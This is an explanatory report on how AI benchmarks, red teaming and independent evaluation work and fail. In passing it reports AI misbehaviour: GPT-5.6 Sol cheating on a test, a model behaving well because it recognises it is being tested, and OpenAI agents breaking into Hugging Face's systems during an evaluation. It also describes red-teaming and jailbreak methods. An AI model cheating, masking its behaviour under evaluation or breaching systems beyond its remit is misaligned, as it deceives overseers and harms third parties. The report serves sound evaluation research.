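Some concentration is healthy, as Koch and colleagues acknowledge. Researchers need a shared test to compare results, and only a few institutions can afford to build a large one. The study records which datasets researchers used, not why, so it can't distinguish the appeal of a prestigious score from convenience. But it shows that a flaw in one popular dataset can affect much of a field. Eight datasets dominated face recognition, and the creators of two had withdrawn them, one after serious ethical violations.

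### Safety scores that rise with general ability

Developers can raise some safety scores without doing any safety work. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) compared safety benchmarks with general ability across 26 chat models. They combined each model's results on 12 ordinary benchmarks of skills such as mathematics and reading comprehension into one capability score. They then calculated how closely the models' ranking by that score matched their ranking on each safety benchmark.

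A correlation of 100 percent would mean the two rankings were identical. A negative correlation means more capable models tended to do worse on safety. Pairs of ordinary capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5 percent.

| Safety benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
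| MT-Bench | Giving replies that people would prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating people alike whatever their age, gender or race | 33.2% |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resisting tricks that people have written to get harmful answers | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology section | Lacking knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon | −87.5% |

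Scores on TruthfulQA and ETHICS correlated more strongly with general ability than scores on ordinary capability tests did with one another. A developer could therefore train a larger model, report a higher "truthfulness" score and present it as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues call this *safetywashing*, and estimate that around half of the safety benchmarks they studied allow it. For example, they criticise Google DeepMind for reporting part of a bias benchmark as a safety result. The benchmark's creators had included that part only for comparison, and its correlation with capability was 76.8 percent.

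The estimate of "around half" depends on what counts as a safety benchmark. The list includes GPQA, graduate-level science questions that most developers report as a test of ability. A safety gain can also be real when the correlation is high, since a model that repeats fewer misconceptions is better for its users whatever the cause. Ren and colleagues argue that such gains will probably arrive anyway, so safety researchers should work on problems that would otherwise go unsolved.

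In an online discussion, *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, one of the researchers also conceded that if all models score within a narrow range, even a perfect correlation leaves little to gain from extra capability. Targeted safety work could then still make a large difference. The study also provides more evidence that people could slant their reports than that they did. Ren and colleagues suggest that companies want good publicity and researchers want grants, but they did not measure how often either motive affected what people reported.

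### The best of ten

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined what developers did on Chatbot Arena, LMArena's public ranking. A visitor to the site asks a question, sees replies from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. A statistical formula turns the votes into a score for each model and gives more credit for beating a strong opponent than a weak one.

Singh and colleagues analysed about two million of these contests, involving 243 models from 42 developers. They found that some developers tested many private versions of a model before release and published only one version's score. Meta tested 27 such versions on the main ranking shortly before it released Llama 4 in April 2025.

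Publishing only the highest score from several versions can raise the published score even if every version is equally good. Suppose a developer submits ten versions, each with a true score of 1,200. Because each version receives a limited number of votes, its measured score is a little too high or too low by chance, with a standard error (the typical size of this error) of 10 points. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the highest of the ten scores will on average be 1.54 standard errors above the true score, so the developer can expect to publish a score of about 1,215.

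| Equally good versions tested | Expected lead of the best score, in standard errors | In points, if the standard error is 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 15 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 20 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 22 |

New votes correct the error, because the winning version's luck does not carry over to new voters. If the site discards the old votes, the expected score returns to 1,200. If it adds an equal number of new votes to the old ones, about half of the 15 points remain.

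LMArena based much of its defence on this. According to its *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, a developer that tested 50 versions would gain only about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that lead would shrink towards zero as more people voted. Singh and colleagues had simulated a much larger gain, but LMArena rightly objected that the researchers had chosen the simulation's spread of scores themselves. The researchers' paper also describes the result inconsistently, as about 100 points from ten versions in one passage and about 50 points from 20 in another.

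Singh and colleagues also submitted the same model to the site twice under different names. It scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. LMArena called this ordinary statistical noise. The margins of error were about 20 points either way, which implies a standard error of about 10. Two such measurements differ by 11 points on average, so a gap of 17 is not unusual. But a developer who can choose which score to publish benefits from this noise.

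Fresh votes do not remove gains that come from choosing between versions that really differ. Singh and colleagues submitted two such versions of a larger model, which scored 1,097 and 1,059. LMArena argues that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. That is true if winning votes on the site means being more useful elsewhere. According to the news report *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, Meta's Maverick model reached second place in April 2025 with a version "optimized for conversationality". This was not quite the version available to the public, and many users who tried the public one wondered why Maverick ranked so high.

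The two sides also dispute whether the system was fair. Singh and colleagues describe private testing as an unstated policy that favoured a few companies, and they found no academic laboratory using it. LMArena replies that it published its rules in March 2024 and that any developer could take part. Both sides have a stake in the answer, since LMArena runs the ranking and several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on it. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, thought LMArena had avoided the main issue. He argued that if companies can test dozens of models and publish only the best result, the site encourages them to game the ranking and deprives the public of useful information.

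By September 2025, LMArena stated in its public policy that all developers may test several versions of a model. It marks a model's score as preliminary until enough people have voted after the public release. These later votes correct for lucky scores in testing, but the scores of the rejected versions remain private.

### The short life of a coding benchmark

A benchmark can go from standard to obsolete in less than two years. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 tasks from 12 open-source software projects. In each task, a model receives the project's code and a description of a problem and writes a fix, which a program then tests. University researchers published the original, larger SWE-bench in 2023. OpenAI paid software developers to remove faulty tasks and released the Verified version in August 2024.

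Developers soon reported their scores on the benchmark with nearly every major release, and OpenAI used it to track dangerous capabilities under its safety policy. Progress then slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in six months, and OpenAI investigated whether the models or the tasks were the cause.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), published in February, examined the 27.6 percent of tasks that models often failed. In at least 59.4 percent of those, the tests rejected fixes that worked. These faulty tests affected about 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, or 16 percent, at a time when the best model was failing only 19 percent. Leading models had also seen some of the tasks and solutions in training. A model can pass a faulty test by remembering the original fix, so a higher score near the top of the scale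 might reflect better memory of those fixes.

OpenAI recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. Scores on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations*, and the company then audited that benchmark as well. Models certainly became better at programming in those months, but developers may also have concentrated on the newly prominent test, and its public tasks may have leaked into training data. The pass rate alone doesn't show how much each of these contributed to the rise.

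OpenAI helped to create SWE-bench Verified, competed on it and then advised everyone to stop using it. It had good evidence, and developers know more about their training data than outsiders do. It also had a motive, because a model from its competitor Anthropic held the record of 80.9 percent. But outsiders can read the tasks themselves. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs the benchmark itself, now labels it "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page, which makes it less likely that OpenAI rejected the benchmark just because it was losing.

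The audit's design is more questionable than its verdict. OpenAI checked the tasks that models often failed, so it was likely to find tests that were too strict. Tests lenient enough to accept fixes that did not work would mostly be among the 72.4 percent of tasks that models usually passed. An audit of a random sample could have found both kinds of error.

Retiring a benchmark also makes new scores hard to compare with old ones. A buyer can't tell whether a model that scores 60 percent on the new test is better than one that scored 75 percent on the old test, unless someone runs both models on both tests. Evaluators could reduce this problem by using the two tests side by side for a while. They could also announce in advance what would make them retire a test, so that the company being measured has less influence over the timing.

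### When a high score costs money

Developers want high scores on a coding benchmark, but on a test for dangerous capabilities, a score above a set threshold may oblige them to add security, delay a release or stop training. A developer whose model is close to the threshold can make the model safer, but it can also test less thoroughly, move the threshold or change what happens when a model crosses it.

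Anthropic made the last of these changes in February 2026. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, required stronger safeguards as models became more dangerous and included a pledge to pause if those safeguards were not ready. Version 3.0 replaced much of this with published plans and regular risk reports. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

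Anthropic's main reason was that a pause by one company would achieve little. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* magazine that it made no sense to stop alone while competitors pressed ahead. Anthropic also said that its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that no company could meet the strictest security requirements without help from others. The complaint about testing is plausible. METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol differed more than twentyfold, so a pledge that depended on such a number would give a lot of discretion to whoever chose the counting rule.

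Critics answered that the new condition weakens the pledge when it matters most, because companies are most tempted to cut corners in a close race. Chris Painter of METR, who had seen an early draft, welcomed the risk reports but warned in *Time* that without fixed thresholds, danger could increase gradually without ever setting off an alarm.

Whether this was reactivity depends on why Anthropic acted. If it rewrote the policy because its models were approaching thresholds that would be burdensome to cross, the case fits the definition. If it would have done the same with weaker models, because of competition and the lack of regulation, the thresholds had little influence. The public record is consistent with both explanations. Anthropic had accepted the burden of a threshold before, in May 2025, when it applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, although it had not established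 that the model needed them.

A company that changes its safety policy could judge its next few models under both the old and new rules and publish the results. Readers could then see whether the company had released any model that the old policy would have stopped.

### When a target helps

Sometimes a target changes behaviour in the way the people who set it wanted. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* concludes that benchmarks in general "shouldn't have worked and, yet, they did." It reports that the ImageNet competition in image recognition guided real improvements for nearly a decade, even though it put researchers under enormous pressure to beat one another's scores.

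A target directs effort well if the easiest way to raise the score is to do what its designers wanted. Whether that is so can depend on small choices in scoring. Ren and colleagues compared two ways to measure *calibration*, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. When a well-calibrated model claims to be 70 percent sure, it is right 70 percent of the time. One measure, the Brier score, combines calibration with how often the model is right, so a developer could improve it just by building a more knowledgeable model. Among chat models, it had a 95.5 percent correlation with accuracy. The other measure isolates the mismatch between confidence and accuracy, so a developer has to work on calibration to improve it. Its correlation with accuracy was 20.1 percent.

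Keeping a benchmark's questions secret makes it harder to train on the answers, but it doesn't correct a benchmark that emphasises the wrong things. In Dave and colleagues' simulation, secrecy narrowed the gap between scores and user satisfaction on most benchmarks but widened it on a few.

The most direct check is to give the models a new test of the same skill. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Benjamin Recht and colleagues collected new photographs by closely following the original ImageNet procedure. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, so the old scores had overstated how well the models would do on new pictures. But the models finished in nearly the same order, and improvements on the old test went with even larger improvements on the new one, so years of competition had produced better image classifiers.

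Singh and colleagues trained a model on varying amounts of Chatbot Arena data. As the share of that data rose from zero to 70 percent, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a set of 500 similar questions with an AI judge, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent. The extra training brought little benefit on other kinds of task. LMArena objects that an AI judge is no substitute for its human voters, so the experiment doesn't show how far the model would have climbed on the real ranking.

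## The work of testing and the people who do it

Visitors who vote on LMArena choose their own questions and can leave whenever they like. Red teamers have to read the harmful text they get a model to write, and they differ in what they can refuse, what they earn and whether they may talk about the work.

### Who tests, and on what terms

Employees have the most secure position, but according to Gillespie and colleagues, they may be unable to refuse a red-teaming request, and confidentiality agreements can stop them from raising concerns publicly. *PersonaTeaming* (2026) reports that red teaming competes for time with product releases, and that companies increasingly divide the work among policy analysts, product managers and subject experts who may be new to it. Public credit goes to the company's team. Google's short documentary about its red team, for example, had over a million views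 by 2025.

Developers invite outside experts to test for particular kinds of harm. Gillespie and colleagues, who give no figures, write that companies reward these experts with prestige, job opportunities and free use of the model rather than money.

For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), the AI developer Anthropic recruited 324 crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online, and told them to "make the AI behave badly". All were in the United States, and nearly all came through Amazon's Mechanical Turk marketplace. Anthropic estimated that they could finish at least two tasks an hour and so earn at least California's minimum wage. It collected the attacks anonymously, so nobody could credit an individual with a discovery. For *STAR* (2024), a Google DeepMind study, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues paid people a local living wage for the time they spent, so that nobody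 gained by rushing.

Crowdworkers often do this work alone, without training or counselling, according to *Worker Discretion Advised* (2025). *Locating Risk* (Qian, Shaw and colleagues, 2025) adds that the people who post the tasks have no standard procedure for warning workers about risks to their well-being.

The volunteers at DEF CON in 2023 ranged from security consultants to children with no programming experience. They worked unpaid on models that companies had agreed to make available, and researchers now call their conversations the DEF CON data. Such events include a wider range of people than most company teams do, but whether anyone acts on the findings depends on the companies' goodwill.

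AI systems already do much of the attacking in published research. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 190 of them automated. Researchers write the attacking model's instructions and supply the computing power. They usually credit any improvement in the attacks to their new method and pay little attention to the instructions.

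### Values, labour and harm

Gillespie and colleagues argue that these arrangements influence which harms companies look for and who suffers in the process. Companies admit that their models may produce harmful content but rarely explain how they decide what counts as harmful. OpenAI said it started with "an initial hypothesis of which areas may be the highest risk" and adjusted as it went. Social media companies began in much the same way. Their early moderators followed the rule "Feel bad? Take it down". Platforms that relied on their own employees often underestimated the harm to women and minorities.

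On labour, the essay describes growing efforts to outsource red teaming, often overseas, where the workers are harder to identify and protect. On harm, it warns that testers may suffer as content moderators have. All three parts of the argument rely on a comparison with commercial content moderation, in which paid workers review posts, photos and videos and remove those that break a platform's rules.

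### How far the moderation comparison holds

Outsourcing is the easiest part of the comparison to support, because crowdworkers and specialist firms already do some red teaming. The comparison on secrecy also applies to red teaming. Red teams have a good reason for secrecy, since publishing a successful trick could help people misuse the model, but confidentiality agreements can also stop workers from describing their working conditions.

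Repeated exposure applies less clearly to red teamers. In *AURA*, Zhang, Amores and colleagues (2024) surveyed 67 people who moderated content, labelled data or red-teamed AI systems. Of the whole group, 61 percent spent 30 to 40 hours a week reviewing or producing content, while the nine red teamers spent a median of 15 hours.

Unlike moderators, who judge what other people have posted, red teamers may have to write as a racist or a sex trafficker to see whether the model will comply. One person in the study read white supremacist blogs to learn how their authors talk. Zhang and colleagues found cases of *moral injury*, distress at having acted against one's own moral beliefs. Red teamers could feel worse about themselves the better they were at breaking a model.

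The victims in a model's output are usually fictional, while a content moderator may have to watch a recording of a real crime. Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Testing AI Tests Us* that knowing the victims are fictional only partly protects testers. They cite a virtual-reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, in which people gave electric shocks to a simulated woman. Participants knew she was not real but still showed physical signs of stress, though the signs were weaker when she communicated only by text.

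Content moderation is therefore a better guide to how companies may organise red teaming than to how much distress it will cause.

### What studies found about testers' health

In *AURA*, people with more weekly exposure tended to sleep worse (a correlation of 0.36), and the link was stronger for long unbroken stretches of work (0.43). The stronger correlation would account for less than a fifth of the variation in sleep quality. Average sleep quality was between "fair" and "good", and nightmares and intrusive thoughts were rare.

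The survey cannot show that exposure caused the poor sleep, and five of its nine red teamers also did other content work. Companies helped distribute the invitation, so people who had already quit because of distress were less likely to receive it.

Pendse and colleagues collected no data on testers. They reason from other occupations and suggest borrowing protections from them, such as actors' routines for stepping out of a role and war photographers' practice of monitoring and limiting their exposure to distressing images, as if it were radiation. They also note that Anthropic's crowdworkers felt positive about their task, so serious distress is not universal.

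The most direct measurements come from a South Korean study, *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026), which recruited 20 students and graduates of regional universities, whom many Koreans regard as inferior to graduates of prestigious universities in Seoul. Each participant spent about 45 minutes trying to make a chatbot express that prejudice and answered psychological questionnaires before and after. Participants received $38 for a session of two to two and a half hours, including an interview.

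| Measure | Change after red teaming | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| Distress | Rose | 1.08 |
| Negative feelings | Rose | 1.00 |
| Awareness of stigma | Rose | 0.71 |
| Regard for their own group | Fell | 0.47 |
| Personal self-esteem | No significant change | – |
| Positive feelings | No significant change | – |

The effect size is the average change divided by the standard deviation of the individual changes, and 0.8 or more usually counts as large. Five of the 20 participants had reactions that worried the researchers, such as shame or a pounding heart. Yet 14 wanted more time, and participants said that helping to protect others gave them a sense of agency.

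Without a comparison group, the study cannot separate the effect of red teaming from the effect of thinking about discrimination for 45 minutes. It also measured only the immediate effect. Kim and colleagues excluded seven applicants with signs of trauma and kept trained staff on hand to watch for distress, so testers without these protections might fare worse.

Most of the other work comes from an overlapping group of researchers. Jina Suh of Microsoft Research co-wrote *AURA*, *When Testing AI Tests Us*, *Locating Risk* and the essay by Gillespie and colleagues, so agreement among these four works is weaker support than agreement among four independent teams would be.

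Low demand for counselling does not show that the work is safe. Gillespie and colleagues criticise organisers who call an event safe because nobody used the therapists on call. Everyone in the *AURA* survey had access to professional support, but only five of the nine red teamers had used it.

### How a team's make-up changes what it finds

In *STAR*, 225 people attacked a language model and 286 judged the resulting conversations; many did both. Judges who belonged to the target group found hate speech in 50 percent of the relevant conversations, while other judges found it in 41 percent. For stereotypes, the figures were 44 and 41 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Attackers who belonged to the target group were not significantly more successful than outsiders.

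On this evidence, background matters more for recognising harm than for provoking it, at least for hate speech in English. The Korean participants drew on their own lives. One private tutor, for example, had the chatbot play a parent who belittles a tutor from a regional university. But Kim and colleagues did not ask outsiders to attempt the same task, so they could not tell whether the participants' experience made their attacks more effective.

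A large team can still lack variety. About 50 of Anthropic's 324 crowdworkers produced roughly 80 percent of the attacks. Because the data was anonymous, the researchers could not check whether the workers' backgrounds affected the results.

Findings also differ greatly between exercises. Weidinger and colleagues grouped samples of conversations from three exercises, and real conversations in which users had flagged a model's behaviour, into 20 themes. The percentages below come from their counts.

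| Source of conversations | Most common theme | Next most common |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's crowdworkers | Help with malicious acts, 21% | Creative writing and sexual content, 16% |
| DEF CON volunteers | AI training and refusals, 18% | Personal and financial data, 13% |
| STAR's paid testers | Gender and race bias, 25% | Racism, 16% |
| Users who flagged a problem | Advice and recommendations, 30% | Image analysis and software, 13% |

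These differences cannot be attributed to the people alone, because each exercise also had its own instructions. But all three largely missed what users complained about most, advice and recommendations, which made up no more than 1.3 percent of the conversations in any exercise.

Part of that gap is reasonable, since red teamers look for abuse rather than poor advice. But *Organization Matters* (2025), based on interviews with 15 red teamers, found that few used research on users to decide which harms to test for.

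### Narrow and broad red teaming

Narrow red teaming means entering prompts until a model misbehaves. Military and security red teams traditionally have a broader job, which includes questioning an organisation's plans and routines. The US military's red-team handbook was once called *The Applied Critical Thinking Handbook*.

Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue in *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, a report from Data & Society and the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, that AI red teams should recover this broad form by also examining the organisation that built the model and the society that will use it. They conducted 26 interviews and observed three public events. They object that public events let people test finished systems but give them no say in systems still under development. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025), by Majumdar and colleagues, makes a similar case and proposes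 testing the whole development process as well as the model.

If a chatbot recommended a dangerous dose of a medicine, a testing team with a narrow scope would record the prompt and the reply, while a team with a broader scope might discover that nobody with medical training had reviewed the product, or that managers had cut the testing period to meet a release date.

The narrow form has practical advantages. Another team can enter the same prompt, the developer can change the model, and both can check whether the fault has gone. Structured instructions also make it easier to compare exercises and find patterns. *STAR* randomly varied the race and gender of the groups under attack and found that the model was more likely to produce stereotypes about women of colour than about white men, which gives the model's developer something specific to correct. A finding that managers rushed a release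 is harder to reproduce, and the managers may dispute it.

But developers may leave fixable faults unfixed. Gillespie and colleagues say it is unclear how many red-team findings companies have addressed. And if a rushed schedule causes the faults, correcting individual replies does not remove the cause. A developer could use narrow tests to find faults and start a broader review when the same kind of fault keeps recurring.

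### What automation moves

An AI attacker can spare people from writing abusive prompts themselves. One red teamer in *AURA* found it reassuring to run prepared prompts and think "I didn't come up with this". Somebody still has to tell the program what to look for, and those instructions affect the result.

Feffer and colleagues tested this by changing only the instructions given to a single attacking model. They adapted five real sets of instructions to three kinds of harm, each at three levels of detail. They used each of the 45 resulting versions to generate 100 attacks on each of five models.

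Attacks succeeded 21.7 percent of the time when the instructions included examples and 14.4 percent when they did not. They succeeded 15.1 percent of the time when the instructions defined the harm and 18.7 percent when they did not. Changing the kind of harm typically shifted the odds of success by a factor of 1.24, nearly as much as the 1.31 from changing the target model. A developer could therefore report a lower attack success rate after rewording the instructions, without making the model safer. The results for examples and definitions are less certain than those for the kind of harm, because they rest on five original texts that also differed in other ways.

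People also choose how to score the attacks. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) applied eight scoring methods to the same model outputs. The choice of method and pass mark could change the success rate and, in one comparison, which model looked more robust. The experiment covered only two models and one set of English prompts, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

In *Organization Matters*, 11 of the 15 red teamers interviewed had high hopes for automated tools but did not rely on the ones they had. The tools have improved since then, and more teams may now trust them.

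Even a team that trusts its tools has to read some of the output to check the scoring. When Feffer and colleagues did this, they found stories of murder, abuse and self-harm. Reviewers like them no longer have to pose as malicious users, but they still read disturbing text they didn't write, which makes their job more like content moderation. Gillespie and colleagues worry that automation will make these workers less visible and divert money from protecting them.

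Automation may not reduce the amount of reading either. The 20 people in the Korean study made 82 attempts in total. The automated experiment produced 22,500, and checking 1 percent of those would mean reading 225.

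## Independence and control of the test

When testers evaluate a company's model, the company often decides whether they get the time and money to read those 225 replies. *Independence* is an evaluator's ability to choose, run, interpret, publish and repeat tests without undue influence from the developer or from whoever supplies the resources. An evaluator can have some of these abilities without the others, so readers learn little from the label "independent" unless they know which ones the evaluator had.

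### Five parts that can come apart

- *Choosing the question.* The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of leading AI developers, describes third-party assessments partly as a way to confirm a developer's own evaluations and safety claims. An outsider who only checks those claims may find that one is false, but will not look for a danger the developer never mentioned.
- *Running and repeating the test.* An evaluator who receives transcripts of someone else's test can't change a prompt and see what happens.
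- *Interpreting the result.* METR decided for itself how to count GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating.
- *Publishing.* OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post about that model.
- *Surviving financially.* An evaluator that depends on one client or one grant may not be around to test the next model.

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) gives protection against blind spots as one reason to invite outside testers. They can provide this protection only if they can choose some of the questions.

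An evaluator may have access to a model but no right to disclose what it finds. According to *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, nondisclosure agreements covered all of METR's early work on GPT-4 and Claude, so METR could not report its findings outside the companies. It asked people not to say it had "audited" either model.

### AEF-1 and the PAAI framework

The December 2025 version of the AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 sets minimum operating conditions for third-party evaluations, which *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) summarises. Evaluators need at least open-ended freedom to query the model, and ideally access to its internal workings. They need enough computing power to explore and revise their tests, and enough time to be thorough. They must also control the scope and methods of the evaluation and the presentation of its results, and be open about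 how they reached those results.

The hypothetical security firm that attacked 20 simulated networks would not meet this standard, because the developer chose the threat, wrote the sentence that the public read, and budgeted for only ten attempts at each network.

AEF-1 applies to one evaluation at a time and assumes an evaluator who already has some access. Adan and colleagues wanted to know whether an evaluator's arrangements make such conditions achievable in the first place, and whether they will last. Their framework, PAAI, takes its name from four questions:

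- *Power*: Who controls the test? *Design authority* is control over what to test and how to score it. *Infrastructure authority* is control over the computing power, data, funding and model access that the test depends on.
- *Access*: On what terms can evaluators use those resources, for how long, and who can withdraw them?
- *Adequacy*: Is the test rigorous enough for its purpose, and does it fit the setting where people will use the system?
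- *Independence*: Can evaluators choose their targets, publish, repeat the test and keep going without anyone's approval?

A team may control only part of a test's design. For example, it might write the questions in its own language but have to use another team's definitions of harm and scoring rules.

Combining the two kinds of power gives four situations:

| | Evaluator controls the infrastructure | Others control the infrastructure |
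|---|---|---|
| **Evaluator controls the design** | *Constrained independence*: the team runs its own test, within the limits of its money | *Dependent innovation*: the team designs a test that it can't run or continue alone |
| **Others control the design** | *Execution without design*: the team runs a test that others wrote | *Extractive collaboration*: the team supplies data or labour for other people's work |

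Each situation needs a different remedy. More computing power would help a team in constrained independence, but a team in extractive collaboration could have plenty and still have no say in what counts as harm.

### Twelve African projects

Adan and colleagues applied the framework to twelve African evaluation projects from November 2022 to December 2025. Three researchers coded each project separately from public documents and then agreed on a description. They classified four as extractive collaboration, five as dependent innovation and three as constrained independence.

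In one extractive case, a study led from Barcelona used fetal ultrasound scans from 120 patients, supplied by hospitals in five African countries. Ten co-authors from African institutions received credit for collecting images, while researchers in Spain did the computing and analysis. The study ran on a single consumer-grade graphics card, so a lack of expensive hardware does not explain the division of work.

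Masakhane, a community of African language researchers, had more control over its Uhura benchmark. It translated two English tests into six African languages, ran them on OpenAI and Anthropic models and published the results independently. But it reached the models through the companies' online services, and the companies could have ended that access. OpenAI also provided free credits for part of this use and employed several of the co-authors.

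Only two projects, Sunbird AI and SAfriSenti, were rated "high" for independence. Sunbird AI, in Uganda, used a foundation grant to pay for about 20 hours of processor time. The South African universities behind SAfriSenti collected more than 115,000 tweets in five languages and analysed them with their own computers and some paid cloud services. Projects that controlled their design but not their infrastructure were rated "partial" at most.

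Part of that pattern follows from the definitions, as Adan and colleagues acknowledge. They count the ability to run and repeat a test as part of independence, so a team without infrastructure could hardly score well. Sunbird's rating also depends on their decision to treat a grant as the evaluator's own resource, even though the foundation may not renew it. They treated company credits less consistently, coding them as partial control for Lelapa AI's InkubaLM and as outside control for AfroBench. Both projects received the same independence rating, so the inconsistency does not change the main finding.

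### Who ran the models in the joint exercises

These results could reflect only a shortage of money in African research. To check, Adan and colleagues also coded the three published joint exercises of the international network of AI institutes, whose members are mostly high-income countries. The exercises were a pilot in November 2024, a test of languages and cybersecurity in February 2025, and a test of AI agents in July 2025. The ten institutes and three exercises gave 29 records, because the United States did not take part in the last exercise.

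Seven of the 29 records do not give the institute's role, because the pilot's report names only its three leaders. Of the other 22, eight describe a leading role and 14 a supporting one. The institute ran models in all eight leading roles but in only five of the supporting ones.

Kenya and Canada are the two members with no record of running a model in any exercise. Canada is a rich country, so national income can't fully explain who runs the tests. Both countries may have preferred to concentrate on translation and analysis. The documents do not show whether either institute asked to run models.

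### Kenya's role, question by question

Kenya's role grew with each exercise. The pilot included results for Swahili, but its report mentions no African role in analysing them. In February 2025, Singapore's institute tested two models in ten languages on its own platform, and Kenyan staff labelled the Swahili replies and wrote the analysis for that language. In July, Kenyan staff also built ten new tasks about fraud, phishing and impersonation.

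| PAAI question | What the record shows for July 2025 | Condition met? |
|---|---|---|
| Who designed the test? | Kenya wrote ten tasks; Singapore supplied the labelling guides and led the analysis | Partly |
| Who controlled the infrastructure? | Singapore ran Kenya's tasks on its own platform | No |
| What were the terms of access? | Access came through the exercise, with no published duration or right of renewal | Not shown |
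| Was the test adequate? | The tasks covered regional risks, but automated scoring was among the least reliable in Kiswahili | Partly |
| Was Kenya independent? | Kenyan staff are co-authors, with no recorded right to rerun the test or reuse its tools | Partly |

The "partly" in the last row is generous because it relies on co-authorship. Under Adan and colleagues' coding rules, co-authorship is not enough to raise an independence rating, and they rate Kenya's independence as minimal.

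Control of the test affects who can investigate scoring errors. Automated scorers and human reviewers disagreed on 15 to 41 percent of cases, depending on the scoring model, and in most risk categories they disagreed most in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. If Kenyan reviewers saw the scorer mark a convincing Kiswahili scam message as harmless, they could record the error, but they would have to ask Singapore to find out whether different scoring instructions would fix it. France's institute, which ran its own variations in the same exercise, tried an alternative scoring prompt.

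Both models in the February exercise had openly available weights, so Kenya would not have needed a developer's permission to repeat the tests. According to public information, Kenya's institute has a permanent team and a multi-year mandate but no dedicated computing power. Adan and colleagues recommend giving every participant direct access to the models and having each lead at least one part of an exercise.

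One institute has good reason to run all the tests, because differences between ten laboratories' set-ups could look like differences between languages. Giving participants the right to rerun the tests afterwards would keep the comparison and let them check it. In its July guidance, the network, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), described third-party evaluators as crucial to trusted adoption of AI. Its members would be better placed to act as such evaluators if they could repeat one another's work.

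### What testers can see, and for how long

With *query-only access*, a tester sends prompts to a model and reads the replies, as a customer would. *Internal access* can include the model's weights, its internal activity as it runs, earlier versions saved during training, and the company's records.

Queries are enough to find out whether a chatbot recommends a dangerous dose of a medicine, but they are a poor way to tell whether a model behaves well only because it has recognised that it is being tested. Anthropic's researchers needed to suppress activity inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 to investigate that.

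Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives two more reasons why testing the finished model is not enough. Developers use powerful models internally long before they release them, so harm can happen before an outsider sees anything. Safety also depends on the company's practices, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model and how staff respond to a warning. Apollo tests models for developers and wanted to become an embedded evaluator, so it had an interest in this conclusion.

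A draft European rule would give public authorities deeper access to AI models. The EU's AI Act mentions access through a programming interface and "further appropriate technical means and tools". According to the campaign group Future of Life Institute (2026), the draft specifies that these means include access to the model's weights, the infrastructure it runs on and every level of access the developer's employees have.

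Developers have a reason to limit outsiders' internal access, because each person who has it could leak trade secrets or the model itself. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of an audit team, on the developer's premises and under a strict nondisclosure agreement.

Good access is of little use without enough time. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside testers only days to evaluate its latest models, compared with months for earlier testers. OpenAI said that automation had made its evaluations more efficient. Automation speeds up running tests, but it helps less with interpreting unexpected results.

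The time testers need depends partly on how rare a failure is. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one conversation in 1,000. A tester who runs 1,000 conversations has about a 63 percent chance (1 − 0.999^1000) of seeing it at least once. Raising that chance to 95 percent takes about 3,000 conversations. If the developer allows 500 a day, the tester needs six days to run them, plus time to investigate any failure found.

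An investigation of OpenAI in the summer of 2026 also took longer than planned. During a cybersecurity evaluation in July, OpenAI's AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, planned to spend two days at OpenAI examining what happened, but spent six days over three visits. OpenAI gave them a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they pointed out gaps in the data. If they had kept to two days, they would have based their report on the incomplete set.

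### Protection for people who test

Researchers can also test a public model without an invitation, but they may lose their accounts or face legal threats. To check whether a chatbot will help with a crime, a tester has to ask it for that help, which a company's terms of use may forbid. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* reports that experts at a workshop held by Stanford, MIT and Princeton called for legal protection for these testers.

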